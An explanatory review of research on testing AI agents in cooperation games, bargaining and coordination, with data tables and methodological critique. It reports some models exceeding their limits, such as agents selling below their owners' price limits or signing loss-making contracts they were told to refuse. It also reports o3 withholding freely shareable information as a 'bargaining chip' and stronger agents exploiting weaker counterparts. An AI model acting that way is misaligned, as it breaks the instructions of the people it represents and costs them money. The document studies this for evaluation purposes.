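The final round is useful because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Suppose the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. With the payoffs from the file swap, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points over ten rounds, one that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32, and one that always defects earns 14.

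Affonso found three patterns of final-round play:

- **Cooperating to the end:** Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56% to 59% of the time in round 10.
- **Defecting at the end:** Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, between 54% and 67% in rounds 2 to 9, and never in round 10.
- **Defecting throughout:** GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

Gemini 3 Pro's record is what we would expect from a selfish agent that predicts its counterpart well. The Claude models passed up an easy gain, which suggests they value something besides their own points. Affonso acknowledges that they may instead not have been inclined to apply last-round reasoning to this decision.

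GPT-5 Nano's play is harder to explain by disposition alone. Against a player that returns cooperation, constant defection earns less than half of what a selfish agent could get. Either GPT-5 Nano didn't foresee that cooperation would be returned, or it didn't act on the prediction. Its scores in other games can't rule out such a failure. Reporting the points each model earned against each fixed strategy would help, because a competent selfish agent would earn much more against tit-for-tat than a poor predictor would.

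The overall cooperation rates also depend on whom the models played. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. Opus 4.6's counterparts had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If *s* is the share of rounds that follow cooperation by the counterpart, then roughly

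cooperation rate = *s* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *s*) × (rate after defection)

If *s* were 72% for both, Opus would cooperate about 68% of the time and Haiku 51%, so the gap would shrink from 32 points to 17. This adjustment is rough and may go too far, because a cooperative agent also draws more cooperation from counterparts such as tit-for-tat.

### Changes between generations

Affonso also reports large shifts between generations of models. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. He calls the OpenAI change a 33-fold decline, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano one. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the rate fell eightfold, to 6.3%.

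A developer's small models are also a poor guide to its larger ones. Among OpenAI's larger models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Cooperation rose across Google's small models but fell in its larger ones, from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures vary too much to show a trend for either company, but they are a good reason to retest an agent after a model upgrade.

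A single model's cooperation can vary widely between tests. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in the shared-pool experiment, cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games. It cooperated more often after its counterpart defected than after its counterpart cooperated. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when it answered without explicit reasoning. The games, prompts and counterparts all differed, so we can't tell which caused the difference. An operator who relied on any one of these tests could badly misjudge the model.

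### When helping is free

In a social dilemma, not cooperating is often a good strategy for a selfish agent. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the incentive to hold back by ensuring that an agent lost nothing by helping. They also told the agents to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others.

Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. They started with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always had two tasks that required four pieces apiece. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request and send as much as they liked, and a sender kept its own copy. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed, and sending information neither cost nor earned the sender anything.

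The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Agents make and answer requests in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as the program, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to reply, so withholding information would lower the result. When the program sent all the replies, the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks, so a poor result would suggest that they lacked competence. The table gives results as a percentage of the program's score.

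| | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored low when nothing was automated, but for different reasons. o3 did almost perfectly once the program supplied the replies, so it was clearly able to ask for information and finish tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests readily but was bad at making them. An operator who saw only the low scores might have tried the same remedy on both.

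This separation is imperfect, however. o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over its requests, although this should only have removed a possible source of failure. One likely reason is that the agents faced far more messages. They submitted 95% of the tasks for which they had all the information when nothing was automated, but only 61% when requests were automated. Unwillingness to help others doesn't explain why an agent would leave its own finished task unsubmitted. The column for automated requests therefore reflects both withholding and difficulty handling many messages, at least for o3-mini. o3's result has a similar problem, since it submitted only 43% of its ready tasks in that condition.

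Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. They gave the agents the best policy as explicit instructions, paid them $1,000 for each piece of information they shared, or hid the other agents' revenues along with system messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| | Original setup | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
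| **o3** | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which suggests that o3 could already have shared more. But o3 still reached only about half of the program's score. GPT-5-mini gained more from the explicit policy than from the bonus, although the automation test had suggested that its main problem was withholding. Perhaps it had failed to identify sending everything at once as the best way to raise total revenue. Hiding information helped the weakest model most and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, so operators can't assume that a remedy for one model will suit another.

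Yadav and colleagues also looked for motives in the agents' private thoughts by searching for phrases about withholding, bargaining power or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". This is fairly good evidence that o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation, since the language matches its behaviour.

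The search isn't direct evidence of how o3 made its choices, because the "private thoughts" were a required field in the answer, where the agent was instructed to explain its strategy. The search also didn't reveal what went wrong with o3-mini. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained the search phrases, yet its output collapsed when the program automated its requests.

The finding that capability doesn't predict cooperation rests on even less. Across the eight models, the correlation between a general capability rating and tasks completed was 0.16. A standard approximation gives the 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* among *n* models:

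tanh( artanh(*r*) ± 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3) )

With *r* = 0.16 and *n* = 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with more capable models being much better or much worse at this task. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that a stronger model can do worse, but eight models are too few to tell how often this happens.

### Whether reasoning training makes agents less cooperative

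Some of the evidence for this comes from single decisions. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared standard and reasoning models from the same developers. Each model decided once whether to contribute to a pool that the program doubled and divided among four players. Affonso's data include similar pairs of models, with results averaged over ten cooperation games that the models mostly played for ten rounds.

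| | Type of test | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | One decision | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | One decision | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | One decision | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | One decision | 99% | 93% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | Repeated games | 31% | 37% |
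| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on** | Repeated games | 29% | 27% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on** | Repeated games | 40% | 39% |

Reasoning was associated with much less cooperation in three of the four single-decision comparisons, but with little change in the repeated games. A plausible explanation is that reasoning makes a model more likely to find the choice that earns it the most points. Giving always loses points in a single decision, but in repeated play it can lead the other player to cooperate. DeepSeek's two models fit this explanation well, since R1 cooperated less than V3 in the single decision and slightly more in the repeated games. But the studies used different prompts and games, so this comparison can't show whether the explanation is right.

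Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Prompting, not training, caused this drop, and the steps may also have given the model a selfish aim. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

When four copies of o1 played the game for ten rounds, they cooperated only about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for four copies of GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have lacked the information to work out how much it could gain from continued cooperation.

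*SODE* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often calculate the payoff from a single turn and defect, even when this earns them less over the whole game. Yet they adjusted to different kinds of opponent more than models trained only to follow instructions, which tended to ignore exploitation or put up with it. The adjustment measure varied a lot by model: it was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B and 0.02 for Olmo. An agent that stops cooperating with an exploiter gets a lower cooperation score, but most operators would prefer it to one that keeps cooperating.

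Other kinds of training can also lower cooperation. *Coopshift* compares models at three stages: after pretraining, after learning from example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Showing the models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. Most of the growth in this effect came before any reinforcement learning.

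The lower cooperation after training may partly reflect better understanding. In one of the games in *Coopshift*, players can give up some of their own payoff to provide a larger total benefit to others. The pretrained models gave 53% to 54% of the time, regardless of the size of the benefit. This is close to chance and looks more like a failure to use the payoffs than like generosity. After learning from example answers, the models gave only 13% to 16% of the time. We can't attribute the whole drop to a loss of goodwill, because the models may have had little goodwill before this training.

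The evidence doesn't support the claim that reasoning training makes agents less cooperative in general. Several reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 did cooperate much less in social dilemmas, and o3 withheld help even when helping would not have lowered its own payoff. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, came closest to perfect play in the same experiment. More likely, reasoning makes agents act more on the incentives they see, for better or worse depending on their goal and how far ahead they look. A direct test would compare one model before and after reasoning training, state the goal explicitly, and measure cooperation both when helping lowers the agent's own payoff and when it doesn't.

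## Testing agents in bargaining

Bargaining gives a tester two things to measure: how large a surplus the agents create, and how they divide it.

### Size and division

In the sale of the folding bike, where the two limits were $45 and $85, the surplus is $40 at any price in between, and only a failed deal can shrink it. The price decides the division:

seller's share = (price − seller's limit) ÷ surplus

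At $80 the seller gets $35 of the $40, a share of 87.5%. To say whether that is too much, a tester needs a standard, and the usual one is the Nash bargaining solution. This is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u* is what a side gets from the deal and *d* is what it would have without one. At $65 the product is 20 × 20 = 400, the highest possible, and at $80 it is only 5 × 35 = 175. The seller's excess at $80 is therefore $15, or 37.5 percentage points of the surplus.

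The Nash bargaining solution is a different concept from the Nash equilibrium. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) remarks that their only connection is the mathematician John Nash. Any price from $45 to $85 could be an equilibrium if each side expected the other to insist on it.

These figures depend heavily on the no-deal payoffs. Suppose the seller has a firm offer of $55 from another buyer. The surplus falls to $30, the Nash price rises to $70, and the seller's excess at $80 is only $10. A tester who overlooked that offer would mistake part of the seller's stronger bargaining position for greed.

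When a deal has several terms, the agents can also change the size of the surplus. Suppose two flatmates are dividing a desk and a pair of lamps, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The desk is worth $60 to Ann and $30 to Ben, and each lamp is worth $20 to Ann and $35 to Ben. The Nash solution gives Ann the desk and Ben both lamps, for gains of $60 and $70. If Ann's agent holds out for the desk and a lamp, and Ben's agent gives in, Ann gets $80 and Ben gets $35. Ann's excess is $20, and her share of the total rises from 46% to 70%. But Ben gets $35 less than under the Nash solution, so the total falls from $130 to $115.

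*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) gives the four conditions that single out the Nash solution:

- **Efficiency:** no other deal would help one side without hurting the other.
- **Symmetry:** sides in identical positions get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** the units in which a side scores its outcomes make no difference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an option that the solution didn't pick makes no difference.

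*Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) says that dropping the last condition leads to a rival standard, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It also cites behavioural studies in which people's bargains did not match Nash's model. An excess share is measured against a chosen baseline, so anyone reporting one needs to state which baseline they used.

### When one agent is stronger

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of unequal agents. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, varying the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted. The agents played three kinds of game, in which they divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote between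 two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

More capable agents raised the joint surplus and also took more from weaker counterparts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues place the switch from fair to exploitative play within the range of current frontier models, and conclude that picking a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement. Whether the weaker side ends up better off depends on which effect is larger. It gains only if

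its new share ÷ its old share > old surplus ÷ new surplus

If a better agent on the other side raises the surplus from $40 to $50, the weaker side's share can fall from 50% to 40% before its owner earns less than the original $20.

The effect differed by game, though exactly how is unsettled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. An earlier version, a Princeton thesis of the same title from April 2026, found the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and the treaty game, while scarce funds and poor coordination were the main limits in the funding game. The thesis used the Nash solution as its fair baseline for the first two games and, for the funding game, Lindahl shares, under which each party pays in line with its benefit from a shared project.

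More test-time compute did not reliably improve bargaining results, just as switching on thinking modes had mixed effects in the opponent-simulation tests. This suggests that the advantage of capable models comes mostly from something other than thinking longer before each message.

### What unequal agents cost people

Project Deal is the best evidence that such gaps affect real people. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel in December 2025, with 69 employees. In two runs, including the one whose trades people carried out, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The real run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

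To separate the agents' effect from that of the goods, Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs, using all 782 transactions. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

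The two price effects nearly cancel, so by these estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the average price by 23 cents. People lose money when their agent is weaker than the other side's.

The participants seem not to have noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides and 1 and 7 each meant that one side had lost out. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fairness averages are weaker evidence than they look, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4. But the participants' preferences also suggest that they didn't notice, and few people could know how much a different agent would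 have got for their bike.

Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude they wanted about $26 more, and after adjusting for this, the difference was around $1. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. The implied 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, which includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus.

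The experiment has other limits. Volunteers from one company traded mostly cheap things with each other, and both models came from the same developer. Nobody set out to make the market adversarial. The price comparison covers only completed deals, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its advantage came from choosing whom to bargain with.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, reran each market dozens of times and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The agents fell short mainly in learning what their people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so an agent could bargain well and still get the wrong book.

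Instructions can matter more when people have tested and revised them than when they are a brief remark such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first." In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had contestants write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that the agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation and also used tactics specific to bargaining between agents.

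Losses outside Project Deal vary in size. In simulated retail sales described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. However, one agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that its user hoped to buy for $500. The 2% average would not reveal a failure like this, so testers should report the worst deals along with the mean.

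### Knowing what the other side wants

If stronger agents win because they predict their counterparts better, telling an agent what its counterpart wants should help it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a car sale. A buyer and a seller, both running on the open model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each had its own random priorities. In some trials, the prompt gave an agent a ranked list of the other side's top priorities.

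Each agent scored the contract from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal. The table gives average scores from 100 trials per row.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse by 0.044. The seller's drop is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance, but the seller showed no sign of the gain a good negotiator should have made. The buyer's gain is also doubtful, because these averages may leave out failed negotiations, as those in the study's second experiment do. If they do, counting each failure as 0 gives the buyer an average of 0.56 with an informed seller and 0.57 with an uninformed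 one.

The agents had registered the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract beliefs from each agent's written reasoning, then checked whether the agent had correctly named one of its counterpart's top five priorities and which way the counterpart wanted it to go. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Much of this accuracy came from reading the priorities in the prompt, but uninformed agents also beat chance by inferring priorities from the conversation.

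To see what the agents did with their beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues computed two numbers each time an agent revised its offer. The first is its concession towards the counterpart:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

The sum runs over the terms that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the counterpart. Δ is the change in the offer on that term, and *d* is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if it wants less. The second number is the agent's own gain on its *K* most important terms:

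*g* = (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ sign(*θ*) × Δ

Here *θ* is the weight of the term in the agent's own score, positive if it wants more and negative if it wants less.

Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price, and cuts its price by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its concession is 0.1. The seller's two priorities are a high price and a large down payment. If it asks for 0.3 more down payment in return, its gain is (−0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.1, so the trade leaves it better off. If it asks for nothing, its gain is −0.05.

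In the experiment, when an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. Sellers tended to make offers in the direction they thought the buyer wanted, and buyers tended to do the opposite. When only one side had the list, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it compares changes within a single turn. If a seller cuts its price and the buyer's next offer includes a larger down payment, the seller appears to have conceded for nothing. But such delayed returns should have raised the seller's final score, and the score didn't rise.

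Final prices were much more closely correlated with the first price named than with how much either side cared about price. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost nothing in return. On average, prices in those deals differed by less than $1,000 from prices in deals where the buyer conceded.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried making the agents name something to give and something to request before they made each offer. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could write sensible single trades, but one agent's package often conflicted with the package the other proposed next. This is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, and here the gap costs money.

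### Newer models and exact values

Some newer models do use information to gain more for themselves. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released up to late 2026. In one game, two copies of a model traded two resources. Each copy knew either which resource the other valued more or exactly how much the other valued each one.

With exact values, copies of GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised their own gain while lowering the total, as in the example of the desk and the lamp. In markets where the second agent had more scope for such counteroffers, they rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain grew by 11.1% of the maximum surplus, and the first agent's shrank by 22.5%. Across all the markets, the pair's total fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. For copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the total rose from 72.1% to 85.6%,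 because exact values helped them find better trades, and both sides gained.

In the second game, two agents haggled over a single price *p*. The score was the Nash product, rescaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0:

score = 4 × (*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*) ÷ (*v* − *c*)²

Here *v* is the buyer's limit and *c* is the seller's. When copies of Grok 4.7 could exchange six messages, telling them each other's exact limits raised agreement from 80% to 100%, so an evaluator who counted only deals would have recorded an improvement. But the average score in completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4.

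When GPT-6 Sol had the same information in this game, it became fairer, and its score rose from 0.71 to 0.83. It therefore used exact knowledge to take more in one task and to split more evenly in another. The result also changed when trades were more complex. With ten resources instead of two, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's total nearly unchanged.

The findings so far fit together once we look at what each study varied and measured.

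| | Agents | Task | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhang, Chen and colleagues** | Over 30 models | Three games with several terms or parties | Capability | More surplus, and a larger share for the stronger agent |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Prices of real goods | Model | Better prices for the stronger agent |
| **Cosentino and colleagues** | Qwen3-235B, repeated with DeepSeek-R1 | A car deal with ten terms | Knowledge of priorities | No reliable gain for the informed agent |
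| **Erdogan and colleagues** | Ten models up to late 2026 | Trades and prices | Ranking or rough signal, versus exact values | More extraction in some models, more surplus in others |

Cosentino and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the information it had, so their result can't contradict the finding that a better model gets better prices. An agent can also get a better price without modelling the other side. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. When there are ten terms to negotiate, a high opening price helps much less, and an agent has to work out which terms to trade for which. The models in the car study date from 2025, and nobody has run the same ten-term test on the newest models, so it would be risky to assume that they would still fail it.

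### Capability, developer and patience

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) most carefully separates the size of the surplus from how it is divided. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, so a poorly chosen quantity wasted surplus even when they reached a deal.

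More capable models created more of the possible surplus. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the developers' flagship models created 98.9% of the maximum surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the oldest tier 91.0%. Much of the oldest tier's shortfall came from two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o-mini (84.6%) and Qwen2.5-14B (89.8%). The tier's third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has reasoning training and reached 98.7%.

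Those two models also signed contracts that lost money for one side in 36.2% and 20.0% of their negotiations, even though the prompt told them to refuse such contracts, while the flagship models never did. In about four-fifths of the loss-making cases, a buyer had overestimated its revenue, so the other side profited from the buyer's miscalculation. Because the two models are also among the oldest, the study can't show that reasoning training made the difference.

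Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort shortened its negotiations but made no statistically significant difference to the surplus (before any cost of delay) or how it was divided. This supports the finding by Zhang, Chen and colleagues on test-time compute.

A model's developer was a better predictor of how the surplus was divided. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These figures don't measure bargaining skill, because one copy's gain is the other's loss and a model's average over both roles is always 50%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91% as a buyer against itself, which could mean that it buys very well or sells very badly.

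Matches between models from different developers settle this. The table shows each flagship model's average share against the other two. The averages and the two figures for Qwen3-Max as a buyer were calculated from the published results.

| | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 60% | 27.3% | 44% |

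Qwen3-Max is mainly a weak seller. All three flagships create nearly the whole surplus when playing against themselves, so ability to create surplus did not predict which model would take more of it. Capability did help within one model family, where GPT-5.2 got a better split than the smaller GPT-5-mini both as buyer and as seller. This agrees with Project Deal, but Project Deal also compared two models from one developer, so its result may not hold for agents from different developers.

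The division depended most on the discount factors, which the prompt gave to both agents to show how much each lost by delay. With a factor of 0.9, $100 agreed in round three counts as $81, and with 0.4 it counts as $16. Buyers averaged 70.9% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 40.2% when the seller was. In equilibrium, the figures would have been about 91% and 13%, so the models responded in the right direction but kept the split closer to even.

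Liang and Xu say that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, and capability for 66% of the explained variation in efficiency. But the four factors in the analysis explain only 15% of the total variation in shares and 7% of the total variation in efficiency. Patience therefore explains about 14% of the total variation in shares, and capability about 5% of the total variation in efficiency. The developer was not one of the four factors.

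This result also qualifies the null finding on instructions in Project Deal. Asking an agent to be tough may change little except the tone, but a mandate that changes how much the agent loses from delay can shift the split a great deal if the counterpart knows about it.

### Why an agent won

*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 5, 2026) relayed Yale University's account of a study of which AI model bargains best. Its figures match those in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, April 2026), which tests five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings but not in the other 200. Formal offers were separate from chat, so it was always clear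 what an agent had offered.

The table gives each model's share of the surplus in valid deals, and the average of its two roles.

| | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47.2% | 77.0% | 62.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 44.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34.1% | 57.7% | 45.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 35.1% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24.3% | 57.6% | 41.0% |

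o3 took the largest share in both roles and also closed the most deals, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. Its opening price as a seller stands out. It asked for 3.04 times its own limit on average, while the others asked for about twice theirs, and then it conceded faster than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite habits as a buyer. It gave up ground fastest, and it got both the smallest share and the fewest deals, so being agreeable didn't even help it to agree.

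Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's play as price discrimination, in which a seller finds out what each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. Their evidence is that o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself. The same pattern could arise if o3 followed one fixed schedule of concessions and some buyers accepted sooner than others.

The published averages allow a rough check. Sellers as a group took 62.9% of the surplus, but they took 75.7% when Flash was the buyer, so Flash gave the typical seller 12.8 points more than usual. If o3 had a special talent for exploiting Flash, it should have gained more than that:

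extra gain = 88.4 − 77.0 − 12.8 = −1.4 points

It gained slightly less. Flash's compliance is enough to explain the result, at least on average. But a seller that read every buyer equally well would also show no extra gain, and with shares near 100%, there was little room for a larger gain.

In the 200 listings where no deal could benefit both sides, some sellers were so compliant that they broke their limits. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time and Flash 9.5% of the time, while copies of o3 never did. An operator who chose o3 for its bargaining record would be relying partly on counterparts that break their owners' instructions.

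The tournament's prompt advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so it tested how well models carry out expert advice more than whether they would have thought of it. Aggressive openings can also be a habit, even when they work. *LLM Rationalis?* found that four leading models opened at the extremes of the possible range whatever their bargaining position, while people adapted to the situation.

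Training can change how much of the surplus an agent gets without making it better at judging its counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the lost deals but reduced the models' share somewhat. The researchers attribute this to a reward that treated walking away from a bad deal the same as accepting it.

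The rules of a bargaining game can produce a lopsided result without any difference in negotiating skill. In the price game run by Erdogan and colleagues, two messages allow one offer and one reply. With both sides' price limits known, sellers running on GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they could only reply. With six messages, the gap narrowed to 74.5% versus 32.6%.

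When an agent wins more, the safest first conclusion is that it did well against the counterparts it faced under the rules of that test. A tester can then look for the reason by changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | If the advantage disappears, it probably came from |
|---|---|
| **Swap the two agents' roles and turn order** | The agent's position |
| **Have a program set the opening price, high or low at random** | The opening price |
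| **Replace the counterpart with a program that concedes on a fixed schedule and never breaks its limit** | A compliant counterpart |

An advantage that survives all three is a good sign of skill, but the tester should also look for skill directly. One way is to change the counterpart's priorities, keep the agent's the same, and see whether the agent offers different trades and gets more for itself. Another is to give the agent a better outside offer and see whether it raises its opening price. Opening high can itself be skilful if the agent does it only when its position is strong.

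Comparing agents with people helps show whether a whole group of models is weak, which ranking the agents against each other can't do. *PieArena* (2026) combined more than 25,000 negotiations between agents with 167 human sessions at a business school, and reports that leading agents negotiate about as well as MBA students.

How long an agent's bargaining advantage lasts depends partly on why it wins. An agent that profits because its counterparts concede too fast will probably profit less as other people upgrade their agents. A high opening price stops working once counterparts learn to ignore it. An agent that works out what each counterpart will accept, and uses that knowledge, should keep more of its advantage, and the other side has the most reason to worry about this kind of agent.

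## Testing agents in coordination

Unlike two agents haggling over a bicycle, two agents improving the same program for the same company have nothing to hide from each other, but they still have to predict what the other will do. If one changes a function to return a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, the program breaks even though each agent did its own job. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that tests of single agents can't detect this problem, because each agent's work looks correct until somebody combines the two.

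### What to compare a team with

A team's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the right one is a single agent with the team's whole workload. Suppose an agent can add one feature to a program 70% of the time, and success on one feature doesn't affect success on another. A single agent with two features to add would finish both 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If a pair of agents with one feature each finishes both 45% of the time, splitting the work has lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points. A tester who compared the pair with the 70% figure would instead attribute a 25-point drop to coordination.

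When the work divides into separate pieces, a tester should also try several agents that never communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes such a comparison. A team of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and could coordinate through a shared forum. The team found 266 flaws, while independent agents running on the same model found 21.

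Most of this thirteenfold gap comes from differences in token use and search scope rather than from teamwork. The team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the gap per token is about threefold. Roughly half of the team's finds were also in parts of the code where the independent agents weren't told to look. Excluding those finds reduces the per-token gap to about 1.5-fold, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the same code. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, though, so it may be worth running both.

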